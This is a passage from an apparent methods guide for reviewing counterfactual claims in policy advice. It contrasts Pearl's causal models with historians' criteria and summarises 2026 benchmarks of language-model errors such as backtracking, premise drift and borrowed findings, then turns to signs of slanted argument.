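| Rival counterfactuals | Rival models that fit the same facts | Modellers can calculate how far the answers differ |

The "nearest possible world" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the worlds most like ours among those where the antecedent is true. The philosopher Kit Fine challenged this in 1975 with the example "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war." The claim seems true, yet a world where someone had disconnected the switch would be far more like ours than a world in ruins. Pearl's method avoids this problem because it changes only whether Nixon presses the button and leaves the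 wiring alone. Levy gives historians an equivalent instruction to keep the antecedent close to real history, but not the consequent. An adviser therefore can't use the claim that small changes are more plausible than large ones to argue that a different decision would have changed little.

The two standards correspond less closely on cotenability. Replacing an equation always lets the antecedent hold, however odd it is. A modeller could set the number of American railways to zero and leave engineers free to invent the car, and the equations would still have a solution. Elster's objection to Fogel, that a society able to build cars could also build railways, would not appear in the calculation unless the model included a variable for engine technology. A reviewer who receives a formal model should therefore also check in words whether its assumptions conflict.

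A formal model can be more exact than a historian's account about redirecting events, provided the analyst has thought of the event. If the United States would have escalated in Vietnam after either the attack at Pleiku or a later incident, the escalation still happens in the model when Pleiku is removed. Whether Pleiku was "the cause" is a separate and harder question. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, describes three closely related definitions of actual causation that Pearl has offered. An adviser can usually skip that question and say what would have happened without the attack, and by when.

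When rivals respond deliberately, the analyst needs to model their choices. Levy points to game theory, in which the analyst writes down every option, how the other side would respond to each, and what each side would gain. This makes the response explicit, but it also shows that some antecedents are hard to defend. If a different choice would have left a leader worse off, the analyst has to explain why the leader would have made it. Levy makes an exception for games with several stable outcomes, where a different choice need not leave anyone worse off.

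### Where they conflict

Historians want to know how the antecedent could have come about, whereas an analyst using do(X) sets the variable without having to say who changed it or why. Levy calls a counterfactual with no such explanation a "miracle" counterfactual, and reserves "plausible world" for those whose antecedent could easily have happened. Lebow objects that surgical counterfactuals are "no more realistic than surgical air strikes". For example, if Nixon had beaten Kennedy in 1960, he would have appointed a different defence secretary, who would have chosen a different chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, and promotions further down would have changed too. Some of those officers might have mattered in the Berlin and Cuba crises.

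This objection is only partly fair to formal methods. In an intervention, the analyst recalculates whatever depends on the changed variable rather than holding everything else constant. If the model includes appointments, they change when the president does. Lebow's example is a stronger objection to the requirement that the analyst list the variables in advance. No analyst would have listed the promotion of a particular naval officer, although it might have decided what happened at sea.

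A fixed list of variables lets a reviewer see what the analyst left out and which equation two advisers disagree about. A historian can add a factor at any point, which makes it easier to include an unexpected cause but also to rescue a failing argument. To combine the two standards, the reviewer can ask a historian or regional specialist what is missing from the list before the analyst calculates anything, and ask for a reason whenever someone adds a variable after seeing the answer.

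The two standards conflict most sharply over backtracking, which means changing the past to explain how the antecedent came to be true. In Joe's case, Pearl's method sets homework to 2 and leaves encouragement at 0.5, for a score of 1.90. A backtracking analyst would reason that Joe would have done 2 units of homework only with more encouragement. If Joe's other characteristics stayed the same, encouragement would have had to be 2.5, because 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.75 = 2. The score would then have been 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 3.30. The analyst would credit the homework with a gain of 1.80, even though most of it comes from the added encouragement.

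Policy advisers can make this mistake without any equations. The claim "If the central bank had raised interest rates in March, inflation would have been higher" may be true if the bank raises rates only when it expects inflation, because a rise would then have been evidence of inflation. But a bank deciding whether to raise rates needs to know what effect the rise would have.

Counterfactuals written by language models can backtrack without any notice to the reader. In Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues' *CoBe*, a test of how models rewrite stories under a changed condition, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 what would have happened if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy. In its version the bone was intact, so physiotherapy was a sensible choice. The researchers expected the fracture to remain and the staff to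 question the decision. An account of a rejected policy can go wrong in the same way if it improves the conditions that led ministers to reject the policy. The reviewer should compare the facts before the antecedent in the actual and counterfactual histories and ask for a reason for each difference.

Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can avoid backtracking altogether. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) describes the problem for a world with deterministic laws, where the initial conditions fix everything that follows. If a person had chosen differently, either something would have broken the laws or the initial conditions would have been different. Lewis accepted a small break in the laws, which he called a miracle, and others accept a different past. Gallow instead gives up a standard rule for combining counterfactuals, so that neither conclusion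 follows.

An adviser doesn't have to settle this debate. Holguín and Teitel (2024) argue in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals* that the debate ignores how much the meaning of a counterfactual depends on context. On that view, both answers about Joe can be right, as long as the adviser makes clear which question each one answers. A decision-maker choosing between options needs the answer without backtracking. An inquiry into whether a minister could have acted differently needs some backtracking, but only as far back as the explanation requires.

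### Two attempts to join the standards

James Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) argued that a dispute over which cause mattered more is a dispute over which counterfactual is more plausible. In a 1996 chapter, he used cellular automata to give a formal basis to historians' preference for short causal chains. Historians can't rerun real events, but an automaton's rules are fully known, so anyone can change one cell and run it again.

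In a long row of black and white cells, each cell turns black at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and otherwise turns white. Suppose the row is run twice, with the colour of one starting cell reversed in the second run. The two runs differ in two cells after one step and eight cells after seven steps. After eight steps they differ in only two cells, which are sixteen cells apart. Stopping at step seven would therefore show a larger effect than stopping at step eight. This rule is regular enough that the effect can be calculated mathematically. With less orderly rules, the practical way to find out what a change does is to run the row again, and analysts can't rerun a country's history.

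Fearon's rule allows only close causes and well-understood mechanisms, but it includes a weaker option for claims that fail it. An analyst may be able to show that the actual outcome would not have happened without the cause, even if they cannot show what would have happened instead. Lebow uses this approach to argue that major changes in the international system depended on chance.

The rule easily excludes Lebow's suggestion that neither the world wars nor the Holocaust would have happened if Mozart had lived to 65. In that story, Mozart creates a new style, other artists take it up, romanticism weakens, and nationalism weakens with it. If each of five steps has an even chance, Lebow puts the chance of the whole chain at 3 per cent. But the rule may also exclude questions that governments need to ask, such as whether an alliance will deter a rival for twenty years. Steven Weber adds that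 analysts who understood the mechanisms as well as Fearon requires would no longer need counterfactuals.

The comparison with a grid is also limited because governments and firms, unlike cells, have goals. They often resist a change that hurts them, which can make its effect fade sooner than it would in a grid. Fearon's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a detailed story about the distant future, but it doesn't show that the effects of every small change in history grow.

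Bayesian process tracing starts from the evidence instead. Process tracing means following a single case step by step through documents and testimony to see what led to what. In the Bayesian version, the analyst estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be under each rival explanation, then adjusts the probabilities of the explanations to match.

Suppose a historian thinks it four times as likely that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba because he doubted Kennedy's resolve as because he feared an American invasion. Documents then emerge in which Khrushchev worries about an invasion. If the historian would expect such documents 60 per cent of the time if Khrushchev feared an invasion and 10 per cent of the time if he doubted Kennedy, they are six times as likely under the invasion explanation. The odds change from 4 to 1 in favour of doubt to 6 to 4 against it, so its probability falls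 from 80 to 40 per cent.

This is Pearl's first step, carried out with documents. The other two steps remain, because knowing why Khrushchev acted isn't enough to establish what he would have done if Kennedy had been tougher. The historian also needs a generalisation about how leaders with that motive behave.

Critics doubt that the method works even for the first step. Zaks (2021), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, questioned the strong claims its supporters make for it. Zaks (2022), in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, asked whether the literature equips a reasonable scholar to analyse even a simple murder. The first difficulty is that the odds calculation needs a list of explanations that exclude one another and cover every possibility. "Adam did it" and "Bertrand did it" don't exclude one another if Bertrand lured the victim to Adam, and an analyst who notices this late has to start again.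 The Cuban example has the same fault, because Khrushchev may have both doubted Kennedy and feared an invasion.

Supporters reply that the rule is sound. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) points out that it only rearranges the basic rule for multiplying probabilities. That is correct, but the rule doesn't supply the 60 and 10 per cent or stop an analyst from counting the same evidence twice. If two memoirs rely on one conversation and the historian treats them as independent, the odds against doubt become 36 to 4 instead of 6 to 4. The method is most useful for locating a disagreement. Two historians who agree on every figure except the 10 per cent know which documents to argue about. A final probability from an AI adviser deserves little trust unless the reviewer can see and change the figures behind it.

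### Which standard to use

The choice depends mainly on whether comparable cases exist and on how far ahead the claim reaches.

| Type of claim | Example | Apply first | Strongest conclusion to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated policy | A subsidy paid to many firms | The formal standard | An average effect with a margin of error, and a range for any single firm |
| Single decision | A president's choice in a crisis | The historians' criteria | A rough probability, given beside the best rival account |
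| Long-run strategic outcome | An alliance that keeps the peace for twenty years | Both, one step at a time | A claim about the early steps and about which outcomes became more likely |
| Untried policy | A tax no country has levied | A causal model, then the historians' questions about reactions | A forecast that depends on stated conditions |

For a repeated policy, it matters little whether the government nearly rejected it. The historians' criteria still help find reactions the comparison missed.

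For a single decision, the formal standard adds a few checks to the historians' criteria. The adviser should separate what happened before the decision from what depended on it, and shouldn't change the earlier facts to suit the alternative. Where statistics on similar decisions exist, the adviser can use them to set a starting probability, then raise or lower it based on the details of the case.

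Some single decisions do have comparison cases. Brexit was one vote, but analysts can use other countries' output to estimate what Britain's would have been without it. The formal standard therefore fits the claim that leaving the EU reduced output. The claim that a Remain victory would have kept the prime minister in office needs the historians' criteria, because no weighted average of other countries' politics could test it. If a sentence makes both claims, a reviewer should split it and test each one separately.

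Neither standard can support an exact claim about a distant strategic outcome. The reviewer should ask for the first two or three steps in detail, including each rival's likely response, and treat the rest as a set of possible outcomes. If the recommendation makes sense in only one of those outcomes, the adviser needs a better argument or a policy the government can reverse.

An untried policy has no record, so the adviser has to use evidence from elsewhere. Pearl cites a theory of "transportability", which sets out when a result from one place applies in another and what an analyst must measure in both. The adviser should list the differences between the two places that could change the effect and say how the estimate allows for each. The policy need not have come close to happening before, but the adviser should still ask the historians' question about who would allow it, because if parliament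 would weaken a proposed tax, the estimate describes a different policy from the one that would take effect. A pilot can supply some of the missing evidence, although rivals may ignore a small trial but fight a national scheme.

The two standards sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose a trial shows that a subsidy raises hiring, but one firm's minutes show that its board approved the new jobs before it knew of the subsidy. The minutes are better evidence about that firm than the trial's average, and they may rule out a claim that the trial's range allows. The trial is still better evidence for deciding whether to renew the scheme.

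## Check for the errors that models are known to make

Both standards apply to human and AI advisers. When a language model wrote the draft, the reviewer can also look for mistakes that researchers have measured in models. A reader can spot signs of many of these mistakes without knowing the policy well.

Measurements of these errors go out of date quickly. Even the tests published in August and October 2026 covered no models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and companies have since released stronger ones. The newer models probably make fewer errors, so a reviewer should pay more attention to the kinds of error than to the error rates.

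### The wrong direction

The test closest to policy advice is *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026). In May 2026 the independent researcher Yanjie He tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 published policy findings. The findings came from peer-reviewed research using methods such as randomised trials and difference-in-differences. For 26 findings, the model had to say whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or shown no significant change without the policy. For the other 14, it only had to answer yes or no to a hypothesis, such as whether a higher minimum wage had reduced employment. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 answers.

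The models were right 79.6 per cent of the time overall, but only 69.3 per cent when they had to give the direction. Their 98.7 per cent score on the 14 yes-or-no questions means little, because the listed answer to every one was "no" and a program that always printed "no" would have scored 100 per cent. People also found the directional questions hard. Three annotators trained in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the direction of all 40 findings and got 63 to 65 per cent right.

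The wording of the prompt made a large difference to directional accuracy:

| Prompt | All 26 directional questions | The 8 with counter-intuitive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72% | 70% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Think step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| List mechanisms and confounders, then answer | 94% | 85% |
| Some analysts see no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

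The last prompt is the most worrying for anyone who commissions advice. The paper describes it as a fictitious "analyst consensus", but it mentions only "some analysts" who argue that the policy had no meaningful effect. Even this cut accuracy from 72 per cent to about what a random choice among three answers would give. The hint was wrong every time, because none of the 26 listed answers was "no significant change". The prompt may also have confused the models by asking a yes-or-no question, whether the outcome would have been essentially the same, and then requiring a direction as the answer. Still, people who brief a model often mention what others think. A reviewer should therefore read the request alongside the draft and be suspicious of any conclusion that repeats an opinion from the request without adding evidence.

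The study found that models fail when the truth contradicts intuition, and that step-by-step reasoning only partly corrects this. In its best example, a group of Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents then came late because they treated the fine as a price for extra care. The models gave the right direction of the effect in only 39 per cent of answers about the fines. The figure was 38 per cent for American right-to-carry laws, which let people carry concealed handguns and which the study lists as having increased violent crime. Step-by-step prompts raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on questions with obvious answers but by only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones.

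The results support a weaker conclusion. Averaged over all five prompts, directional accuracy was 68.2 per cent on obvious questions and 69 per cent on counter-intuitive ones, so intuition can't explain most of the errors. Accuracy averages about 79 per cent on the six counter-intuitive questions that aren't about day-care fines or gun laws. A gain of 13.8 points is also worth having. GPT-5.2 scored 94.3 per cent on all directional questions and 94.5 on the counter-intuitive ones, so not all four models shared the weakness. Some of the listed answers may also be wrong. The paper acknowledges that researchers still dispute the effect of right-to-carry laws, so a model marked wrong there may only have given the minority view.

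Another explanation for many of the errors is that the questions named no baseline. For California's 1988 tobacco programme, the listed answer is "increase", because people would have smoked more without it. But Americans were smoking less each year anyway, so smoking would probably still have fallen without the programme, but more slowly. A model that answered "decrease" could have correctly meant this, or it could have mistakenly given the effect of the programme instead of the effect of removing it. Where the listed answer was "increase", 72 per cent of the wrong answers were "decrease", which fits both explanations as well as it fits the study's own. The step-by-step prompts may have helped partly by letting the models work out what the question meant.

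Advisers' drafts can contain the same confusion. A sentence such as "Without the scheme, unemployment would have fallen" can mean that the scheme kept unemployment up, or that unemployment was already falling and the scheme only sped this up. The reviewer should rewrite every such sentence as a comparison between two worlds in the same year, then check that the summary, the body and any cited study give the same direction for the effect.

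Asking a model the same question ten times and taking its most common answer raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive directional questions only from 69 to 71.9 per cent, because a model that was wrong usually gave the same wrong answer each time. Getting the same answer repeatedly is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, though questioning the model in different ways can reveal more.

### Findings borrowed from somewhere else

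Advisers often support a claim about one place with a study from another. *EconCausal*, the source of the prompt for listing causal claims, mainly tests how well models make this kind of inference. Its October 2026 version tests 19 models on findings from leading economics and finance journals. In one task, the model is given the result of one study and predicts the result of a related study in a different setting. For instance, it might be told that a larger subsidy raised insurance take-up in China's Jiangxi province, then asked to predict the effect of a subsidy on an American insurance exchange.

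The models correctly predicted the direction of the second study's result in 74.75 per cent of the 415 pairs, compared with 70.12 per cent for a program that simply copied the first study's direction. In the 124 pairs where the two studies disagreed, seeing the first study lowered the models' accuracy from 55.81 to 44.27 per cent. Where the studies agreed, it raised accuracy from 83.32 to 87.74 per cent. Since about 70 per cent of the pairs agreed, relying on a precedent is reasonable when nothing else is known, but the draft may present the resulting guess as a finding about the new place.

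On the pairs that disagreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80.6 per cent right, Claude Opus 4.6 got 66.1 and GPT-5.2 got 47.6. Some of Gemini's lead might come from remembering the papers. In a separate check, it was given descriptions of the setting and variables of 68 papers, and it named the title, an author and the journal for 77.9 per cent of them. Its accuracy on all pairs also fell from 90.6 to 82.2 per cent on a set built around papers released after August 2025. But the two sets differ in other ways, and the researchers found no reliable link between recognising a paper and answering correctly.

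More reasoning does not reliably stop models from accepting a false study result. When the researchers reversed or otherwise falsified the first study's result, raising a GPT model's reasoning effort from minimal to low improved its answers. Raising it further, or switching on extended thinking in a small Claude model, lowered accuracy by 9.7 points on average, as the models agreed more often with the false result. Each test used only 100 questions. Three economists who answered ten of the questions with falsified results got 23.3 per cent right, compared with 50.3 per cent for the commercial models on the same questions, so an expert who trusts a misquoted study is no more reliable than a model.

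The models were worst at predicting that a policy had no detectable effect. They correctly predicted 77.58 per cent of positive effects and 64.02 per cent of negative ones, but only 19.16 per cent of the cases where the study found no statistically significant effect. This is partly excusable, because a real effect can fail to reach significance in a small study, and because most findings in the set are positive or negative, so predicting an effect is usually the better guess. But when a finance ministry is deciding what to cut, it most needs to know which programmes achieved nothing.

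Zhao and colleagues suggest a reason why models infer too many causes. Writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore" but seldom say that two events are unrelated, so models learn from text with few examples of unrelated events. The survey also describes the opposite fault, "causal neglect", in Alibaba's Qwen models, whose answers often cited a lack of information even when the text contained enough evidence for a cause. A reviewer should therefore question a draft in which every programme worked, and also one that calls the evidence unclear without identifying what is missing.

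When a draft applies a finding from one setting to another, the reviewer should check that it compares the two settings. *EconCausal* used a model to classify the explanations behind wrong answers, and the model classified 26.1 per cent of them as applying the first study's result without any qualification. If a draft uses the effect of a wage subsidy in Germany to show what one did in Portugal, it should state which differences between the two labour markets could change the effect and why they don't.

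### Steps missing from the story

A strategic adviser usually has to tell a story in several steps rather than predict a direction in one word. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) examines such stories using a test called WhatIfBench. It contains 220 open questions, of which 113 are on science and technology, 79 on history and society, and 28 on both. The researchers collected them from websites where people discuss imaginary scenarios, including Quora and an alternate history forum. Nobody knows the true answers, so the test scores the explanations.

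A program first splits the answer into separate claims and builds a causal graph by drawing an arrow wherever one claim seems to cause another. A judge then accepts each arrow only if the answer states both claims and clearly links them. Suppose an answer contains the sentences "Without the subsidy, firms would have hired fewer apprentices. Exports would have fallen." If the program draws an arrow from apprentices to exports, the judge should reject it because the text doesn't connect them. The process score is the share of arrows accepted. The judge also rates the whole answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether it covers the main mechanisms and acknowledges uncertainty. The final score is the average of the process score and the criteria score, each out of 100.

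GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56.33. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 scored between 52 and 55. Every model's process score was 8 to 16 points lower on history and society than on science, while the gap on the written criteria was only 2 to 5 points. So the models mentioned nearly as many of the important points on historical and social questions as on scientific ones, but connected them less well, and most policy advice concerns historical and social questions.

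Wang and colleagues then sorted the weak answers, those with a final score below 60, by type of error. One answer can have several.

| Error | GPT-5.5 | The other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Causal gap: a step with no supporting mechanism | 49.3% | 59.9–70.3% |
| Broken chain: the story loses its thread over several steps | 42.0% | 37.0–55.3% |
| Missing mechanism: too little detail on how the change works | 18.8% | 29.7–57.2% |
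| Premise drift: a return to facts that the premise has ruled out | 14.5% | 30.3–38.8% |

These percentages cover only weak answers, so a reviewer can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary draft will contain an error. They are also partly circular, because the researchers used the scores and the judge's comments to assign the labels, and an answer with many rejected arrows is likely to be weak by definition. The ranking of the errors by frequency is more informative. Even the best model left gaps in about half of its weak answers, but it dropped the premise in about one in seven.

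One published example is a middling answer to the question of what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War. The answer reads well. It predicts a modest military benefit and a larger social one, and mentions the women who already ferried aircraft for the army. It averaged 5 out of 10 on the written criteria. Its lowest mark, a 3, was for never explaining how the United States would have come to allow women into combat. That omission would have left a blank entry on the reviewer's form, under how the antecedent could have come about. The answer also left out how the services would have recruited the women, ranked them and assigned them to units, and it ignored the Soviet women who did fly in combat.

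### What the score measures

The process score measures whether a text supports its own links, not whether those links are true. A false story could get full marks if every step leads clearly to the next, and a true story would lose marks for skipping an obvious step. The final score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model is right about an alternative history.

The marking is also strict, because the judge is instructed to reject an arrow by default and to choose the lower of two marks when in doubt. The models were only asked to answer "carefully and directly", with no instruction to spell out mechanisms, so some gaps may be omissions that a model could have filled if asked. Prompts designed for causal questions raised GPT-5.5's score, but only to 67.25 at best. The program that draws the arrows also makes mistakes. Human auditors found that 88.7 to 92.3 per cent of its arrows were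 valid, so an answer can lose marks for a link it doesn't contain.

The judge, GPT-5.4, may also favour the winning model because the same company made both. The researchers therefore repeated the marking with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The six models finished in the same order, and their scores changed by 0.63 points on average. Claude Sonnet 5 scored GPT-5.5 slightly higher than GPT-5.4 had, at 65.06, and scored Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.7 slightly lower, at 58.90. Favouritism towards models from the same company is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking. The two judges could still share a bias that people don't have. Human raters' final scores had a correlation of 0.937 with each other and 0.833 with the automatic scores, so the automatic scores are close enough to human ones for comparing models but not for approving a single answer.

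A separate study, *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), shows which stage of counterfactual reasoning models tend to get wrong. It tests four stages separately, giving the model the correct results of the earlier stages each time. In its example, a pupil without tutoring studies five hours a week and scores 78. The model has to identify the variables (tutoring, family income, study time and exam score), draw arrows to show which affect which, recognise that tutoring is what changes, and work out that with tutoring the pupil would study nine hours and score 85.

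Models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly scored above 90 out of 100 for drawing the arrows once they had the variables. They found it harder to identify the intermediate step, such as study time, because texts often leave it out. On a set of simple what-if questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.6 for identifying the cause but 74.1 for the intermediate step, while GPT-5 scored 92.3 and 87.4. Models also had difficulty working out the final result, even with the correct graph, and Gemini scored 75.2 on that task. A tidy diagram in an AI-written report is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. Reviewers should first check where each intermediate step in the diagram came from.

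A model can also invent an intermediate step that is too specific. When models were given the sentence "A person is running a marathon and collapses", a prompt that explored several lines of thought led them to answer "lack of training" or "overexertion". Yang and colleagues count these as errors of overthinking because the expected answer was "dehydration". But the sentence doesn't mention dehydration either, so all three are guesses. An adviser who picks one should cite evidence for it or present it as one of several possibilities.

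### Familiar answers to changed questions

A model may reproduce a well-known answer when the facts of the case call for a different one. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with about 1,200 questions that use made-up names, so that a model can't rely on what it knows about the world. An invented question of this type would be: "Zib causes Wog, and only Wog causes Tef. Zib happened. Would Tef have happened without Wog?" The paper, published in March 2026, reports that most models did about as well as random guessing. However, a preprint dates from 2025, and newer models do far better. When Wang and colleagues ran the same test on their six models in 2026, the models scored between 76.74 and 85.71 per cent.

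DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on those formal questions but fourth on the open ones. A model that applies stated rules well may still give an unsound account when it has to supply the rules itself. The reviewer can assume that a recent model will usually follow a short, explicit chain of reasoning correctly, and can spend the time checking whether each link is true.

Strategy games test the same tendency in situations where the right choice depends on what other players do. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs of two famous games to test whether models adjusted. In their ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 4 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A player who defects alone earns 6 and leaves the other with 1. Defecting therefore earns more in a single round, whatever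 the other player does. In the changed version, each player earns 6 if both cooperate, and a player who defects alone earns only 4. Cooperating now earns more on average if the chance that the other player cooperates is above one in three.

Many models moved towards cooperation, though often late. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 remained more cautious and often missed the better outcome. Rock-paper-scissors was harder. The researchers tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper, which makes paper attractive and scissors the natural reply. The best mixture is then 60 per cent scissors and 20 per cent each of rock and paper, but many models stayed close to a third each. An opponent who noticed this could always play paper and win two-thirds of a point per round on average.

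The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and games with fixed payoffs are much simpler than diplomacy. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) reports that describing a game in a different social setting can change a model's choice, even when the payoffs stay the same.

In a policy draft, a model may predict a standard strategic response that ignores the case's own numbers. For example, it might write that a rival airline would have matched any fare cut because rivals usually do, even though the draft's figures show that the rival was losing money on every seat. The reviewer should list each player's options, work out from the draft what each player would gain or lose, and check whether the predicted response still makes sense. Labels such as "arms race" and "price war" call for this check because they suggest a familiar outcome.

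### Signs in the text

The examples below come from an invented report on an island ferry. The report claims that the island would have lost a fifth of its population if the government had ended the ferry's subsidy in 2020.

| Error | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Summary and body disagree, or a sentence with "without" has two readings | The summary says the subsidy raised rents, but the body says rents would have been higher without it |
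| Echoed opinion | The conclusion matches a remark in the request and adds no evidence | The request mentions that "locals fear an exodus", and the report predicts one |
| Borrowed finding | A study from elsewhere, with no comparison of the two places | "Norwegian ferry subsidies kept islands populated, so this one did too" |
| No null results | Every measure had an effect | The subsidy, a tourism campaign and a new website all "boosted" the island |
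| Premise drift | Something the antecedent removed comes back | The ferry closes in 2020, but nurses still commute on it in 2023 |
| Causal gap | Two events side by side with nothing between them | "The ferry would have closed. The school would have lost its teachers." |
| Broken chain | The last result can't be traced back to the antecedent | The report ends with a fall in fish prices that no earlier step explains |
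| Missing mechanism | An outcome happens, but nobody does anything | "The local economy would have contracted" |
| Familiar script | A standard reaction that contradicts the draft's figures | A private operator "would have stepped in", on a route that loses money every year |

Premise drift is easiest to find with a list. Before reading on, the reviewer writes down everything that disappears with the antecedent. On the island, this includes the ferry's timetable, its crew's wages, and the freight and visitors it carried. The reviewer then searches the rest of the draft for each item. The reviewer also checks the baselines this way, because a statistics office that forecast the population before 2020 probably assumed that the ferry would keep running.

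To find gaps and broken chains, the reviewer numbers the events, draws an arrow for each "so" or "as a result", and writes beside it who acts and why. For example, "The school would have lost its teachers" requires someone to decide to leave, perhaps a teacher who lives on the mainland and can no longer get to work. If nothing in the draft supports an arrow, the reviewer should leave the space beside it blank rather than fill it in from general knowledge, because a reader can supply a plausible missing step in almost any story and then forget that it wasn't in the draft.

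Some of these signs are stronger evidence of an error than others. If the analysis has a commuter taking a ferry that no longer exists, it contradicts itself, and any claim that depends on that trip fails as written. A summary that contradicts the body also fails until someone finds out which is right. But a missing step may only mean that the author kept the report short, a finding from Norway may still apply to the island, and three programmes may really have had three effects. In these cases, the reviewer should send the passage back and ask for the missing step and a source for it, the differences between Norway and the island, or the results of the programmes that the report left out.

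## Look for argument bent towards a conclusion

A draft can avoid every error in the previous section and still mislead if its author's choices all favour the same answer. Levy calls scenarios "counterfactuals of convenience" when writers construct them to support a historical interpretation or political preference they already hold. Some advisers do this deliberately. Experiments suggest that honest experts also do it without noticing, and language models show some of the same tendencies.

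### Why counterfactuals are easy to slant

Because no later event can settle a counterfactual claim, its author risks less than a forecaster does.

A counterfactual also involves many choices. Four possible starting dates, four baselines and three end dates give 48 versions of the same comparison, and a writer can publish the one that best suits their conclusion without writing a false sentence.

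Vague wording gives further protection. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context. A minister may act as if an adviser meant 0.9, and the adviser can later claim to have meant 0.1.

### Forms of slant and their signs

In an invented case, an energy ministry closed an old gas storage site in 2019 and built a new reserve in 2021. The country had no blackouts last winter. A report credits the ministry's gas policy with preventing 12 days of blackouts and recommends doubling the reserve.

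The report starts its alternative history in 2021, with a ministry that never builds the reserve. If it started in 2019, with a ministry that kept the old store open, there might have been only 5 days of blackouts to prevent. A convenient branching point often comes just after a mistake by the side the author favours, or just before one by its opponents. The reviewer should look at the two or three decisions before the chosen date and ask why the story doesn't begin with one of them.

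A baseline that favors the conclusion is easiest to spot when it changes within the draft. The draft might compare gas prices with the worst month of the previous winter, but supply with a ten-year average. Each comparison may be defensible, but the author should explain why the baselines differ.

An analysis can also count near misses selectively. The report describes an evening in January when the grid came within an hour of failing, and presents it as proof that the country needs a bigger reserve, but it leaves out a leak in February that nearly emptied the reserve. A reviewer can check for this by searching for "almost", "nearly" and "narrowly" and noting which side of the argument each near miss supports.

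An author can reveal a double standard by asking for evidence selectively. The report rejects a rival plan to import gas because nobody can be sure that foreign suppliers would have delivered, yet it assumes that the same suppliers would always have been willing to fill the reserve. Levy notes that changing who is involved in a case can expose a double standard in someone's moral judgements. A reviewer can do the same here by imagining that the ministry had proposed the import plan and asking whether the objections still seem fair.

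One sign of a bent argument is a long, vivid description of an outcome with no estimate of its probability. Two pages on surgeons operating by torchlight may persuade a reader that blackouts were likely, although they only describe what a blackout would be like.

Political leaders often claim credit for preventing disasters, and sometimes they deserve it. The claim is weak if the only evidence of danger is that the government acted and nothing went wrong, so the reviewer should look for a forecast of the disaster made before the policy took effect. Suppose the grid operator had estimated, before the winter, a 20 per cent chance of a 12-day blackout without the reserve. There would then have been an 80 per cent chance of avoiding that blackout anyway, and the reserve would have prevented an average of 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 days of blackout.

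### Experts and their close calls

Philip Tetlock studied this behaviour in professional observers of world politics. His 1998 article, subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right", describes two opposite uses of near misses. In the first study, experts judged claims that history had nearly taken a different course. They tended to reject those that threatened their preferred theory of why events had turned out as they did. In the second, Tetlock asked experts about their own forecasts after the outcomes were known. Those whose forecasts had failed tended to accept that the predicted outcome had nearly happened. Both tendencies were stronger among experts with a greater need for simple and settled explanations.

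It is suspicious when experts treat history as hard to change if a counterfactual threatens their theory, but easy to change if they are defending a failed forecast. This inconsistency does not show that any particular expert was wrong, since someone with good evidence for a theory has a reason to doubt a story that contradicts it, and some forecasts do fail by a small margin.

*Forecasting Tournaments* describes a related defence, in which the forecaster says that only the timing was wrong and the event will still happen. An adviser who predicted a trade war by 2024 can go on predicting it indefinitely, but a date in the original claim lets a reader mark that forecast as wrong.

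Experts can also revise their explanations after an outcome nobody expected. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls what American experts believed before Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Liberals worried that President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism. Conservatives thought the West could contain the Soviet system but that the system would not change. Gorbachev's reforms contradicted both views, yet almost everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives said Western pressure had forced the Soviets to transform. That may be true, but it implies the counterfactual that there would have been no reform without the pressure, and it credits the policy with a result its supporters had not expected. When a draft explains a success this way, the reviewer should check whether the explanation appears in anything the policy's supporters wrote beforehand.

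### Framing and unpacking

Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when some kind of peaceful ending to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. Logically, both questions have the same answer, because peace is inevitable only once violence is impossible. The experts answered them almost side by side in one questionnaire, but they systematically saw the outcome as considerably more open when the question was about the violent alternatives.

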